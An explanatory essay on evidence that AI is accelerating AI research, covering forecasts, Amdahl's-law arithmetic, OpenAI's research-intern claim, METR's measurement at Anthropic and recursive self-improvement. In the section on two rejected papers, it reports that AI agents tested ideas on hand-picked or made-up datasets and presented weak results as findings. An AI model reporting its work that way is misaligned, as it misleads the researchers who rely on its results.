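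Anyone who had given such low odds had good reason to expect faster progress on hard problems with checkable answers. A forecast about AI research also needs an assumption about the rest of a researcher's work, and people's assumptions differed widely. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society gradually, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They defended this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, five days after the ICPC final.

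GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in a heading that readers won over by this might not have understood their argument. The same model had just supplied eleven of OpenAI's twelve accepted programs at the ICPC. Their warning suggests that one disappointing model was poor evidence for their view, and the same presumably applies to one medal as evidence against it.

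OpenAI set itself public goals the following month. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme, so the company had probably been working towards them before the medals.

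The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast partly because of AI's result at a mathematical olympiad, rather than a programming contest. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) now predicts AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel traces the progress from models that could barely solve high-school contest problems in 2024, through the gold medal in 2025, to a model that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The medal alone did not persuade Patel, whose view changed mainly in the three months before the November essay.

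Other forecasters changed their views because of estimates of what was happening inside the laboratories. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic's staff were working about 1.55 times as fast with AI, and about 1.75 times as fast on research engineering alone. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

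METR's estimate of about 2 therefore surprised many specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it shouldn't have. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. With estimates like these available, a contest result from the year before added little to forecasts.

### Three forecasts from the same medals

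A medal can support very different forecasts, depending on what else a person believes.

One argument is that AI systems used general reasoning to solve hard problems they could not have memorized. On this view, research also depends on general reasoning, so the systems should become able to do all research work as they improve.

The problems were new, but the reasoning may not have been general, since NVIDIA's small model reached gold-medal level mostly through contest practice and feedback. The claim that research requires only reasoning is even weaker, because research also takes memory and a sense of when to give up.

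More sceptical forecasters expect AI to improve faster at work that is easy to check, because the systems relied on easy checks both in training and in choosing answers. Much of research is hard to check, including the choice of a question and the decision to abandon an approach. These forecasters expect that people will still have to do that work, which will slow down the rest of the research.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that developers can't train models on work that is hard to check. AI has improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, for example, although people judge the results. Developers can also have people or other models judge the work, or use a measurable proxy for what they want. These methods are less exact than hidden tests, but models may still improve with them.

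Forecasters can also accept that AI will remain poor at unspecified work and still expect research to speed up greatly. Researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. If AI does these jobs many times faster, people can spend their time on the decisions that need good judgement and finish far more projects. This forecast depends on how much of the work is well specified.

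### How far can partial automation go?

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on well-specified work and 40 on everything else. If AI does the well-specified work ten times as fast, those 60 hours become 6 and the project takes 46 hours. The researcher can then finish about 2.2 projects in the time one used to take.

In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by this factor:

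speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With f = 0.6, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 2.5, because the other 40 hours remain even if the AI finishes its part instantly.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI is about ten times as fast as people, making it faster still has less effect than giving it more of the work. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. If Claude did that 26% instantly, all of that research and development together would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

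The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but in practice it might grow or shrink. A researcher with ten times as many results has more to read, and someone has to review the extra code. But when experiments are easy to run, they can replace some of the thinking. A researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of five ideas to test can have an agent test all five.

The code output of Anthropic's contributors rose eightfold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that work other than coding does not rigidly limit output. If coding had taken half of their time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. Thomas Kwa, who made the July estimate for METR, concluded that researchers had become more than twice as productive, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

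The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. But AI might write longer programs for the same job, or people might use the extra code to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. In either case, code output could rise eightfold while research sped up much less.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met Altman's target. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition therefore covers the kind of work AI was already best at. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

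Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also objected that much of the evidence was about spending. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The research organization ran agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. These figures show that researchers find agents useful enough to run all day, but a day of agent running time may achieve much more or much less than a day of human work.

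OpenAI also found that agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose from January to July, both on tasks that would take a person a short time and on longer ones. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. On METR's time-horizon tasks, an agent works alone from a complete description, so a success there may count for more than one in OpenAI's data.

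The company also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and every category grew by August, especially technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction. Agents could be bad at planning, or researchers could prefer to do it themselves, but in either case people were still doing most of the work that hadn't been specified in advance.

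Agents took over some work that depends on local knowledge. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours to help researchers whose experiments weren't running. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. Earlier models tested by METR had struggled with unwritten knowledge about a project, so these declines are a sign of progress on one way engineering differs from contests.

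OpenAI did not claim that research was speeding up by as much as these figures. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time, as the formula implies. In the 100-hour example, the unspecified work grows from 40% to 87% of the researcher's time only because the other work shrinks.

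### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR had data that was not available to OpenAI's readers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. They examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

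The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said the drop could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

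*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the faster rise in scores was not explained by growth in training compute, which could speed up the rise without better research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

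Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The published case therefore depends heavily on trust in METR, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate and had not expected such a large speed-up.

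The index also consists mostly of benchmarks with clear answers, so a doubled rate of progress on them doesn't mean that the models are improving twice as fast at choosing projects or judging results. The faster progress does show that a laboratory can speed up research a good deal while people still make most of those choices.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers there by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

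Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search has to go more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates that it has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is consistent with better methods normally supplying between half and two thirds of the progress. If they supply half, for instance, tripling the speed of the search makes overall progress 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 times as fast.

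Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the labour times the square root of the computing power. To make methods improve three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about 10 times.

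Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12. But the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so such reports deserve some suspicion.

By Amdahl's law, Cotra's figure of a tenfold speedup for researchers would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work they used to do, even if it did its part instantly. Either very little unspecified work would be left, or AI would be helping with that too, and both are hard to reconcile with the view that unspecified work is still a serious bottleneck.

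However, the result is sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR considers plausible, Cotra's first steps imply that researchers are between 2.1 and 2.6 times as productive, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. If AI did 60% of the work ten times as fast and people did the other 40% at the old speed, researchers would be 2.2 times as productive. That division of work is therefore consistent with the low end of METR's range, but not with the middle.

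### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other resources.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment the same week, and Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

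The statement is therefore partly a forecast. It is still significant because a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors, though it might also want them to think its progress is fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

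### Two rejected papers

The best direct evidence for a remaining bottleneck comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 for its own use of AI models, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It could not look up the answers because the original papers were not public.

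The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to the original authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

The agents also managed their projects badly. Each abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Each finished with hours to spare and more than half of the money for AI models unspent. The agents had other AI systems review their papers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of improving the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

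The original authors had spent months on their questions, so a person with only six days might have failed too. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Still, the complaints were about basic matters, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and more time would not have helped because the agents didn't use the time they had.

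In November three of the researchers on that study, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, founded an institute on the effects of AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but think most tests of progress towards it cover only verifiable tasks.

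The two rejected papers are good evidence of a gap, but they can't show that it is growing, because nobody ran the same test on earlier models. Results on freelance projects and METR's messier tasks suggest that AI has also been improving quickly at less tidy work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which would show whether open-ended research is an exception.

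### Does AI research need open-ended judgement?

Patel accepts that AI is better at solving problems than at choosing them, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more than a hundred proofs. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and it can find out by experiment. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could be very valuable to the company even if it never invents a theory.

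Patel cites the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already available. If many advances can be made from existing ideas, persistence and wide reading may be enough to find them.

TasteVal gives Patel's argument some support, because its best model reached the experts' scores with less computing power, mostly by combining known methods. But those experiments were small and quick to score, and their results might not hold for large models. Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because checking a finished proof by computer costs far less than testing a new training method at full size.

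Patel had long been sceptical that other jobs would be automated quickly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalled arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel still thinks it is wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can do all white-collar work. The change of mind about AI research depends on these weaknesses mattering less there than in other jobs.

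Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that faster research will keep accelerating itself for long. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%, and thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to do all AI research by itself sometime in 2027.

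The main disagreement is over what happens when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AI to use them so much more efficiently that each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident in a long chain of such improvements. METR's measurements don't settle this, because Anthropic's computing power was growing during the period they cover, and a doubled rate of progress could be either the start of a runaway process or a one-time increase.

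If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra, who calls that extrapolation naive. Cotra also considers the case where ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Anthropic would then need ever more AI labour just to keep up its present pace.
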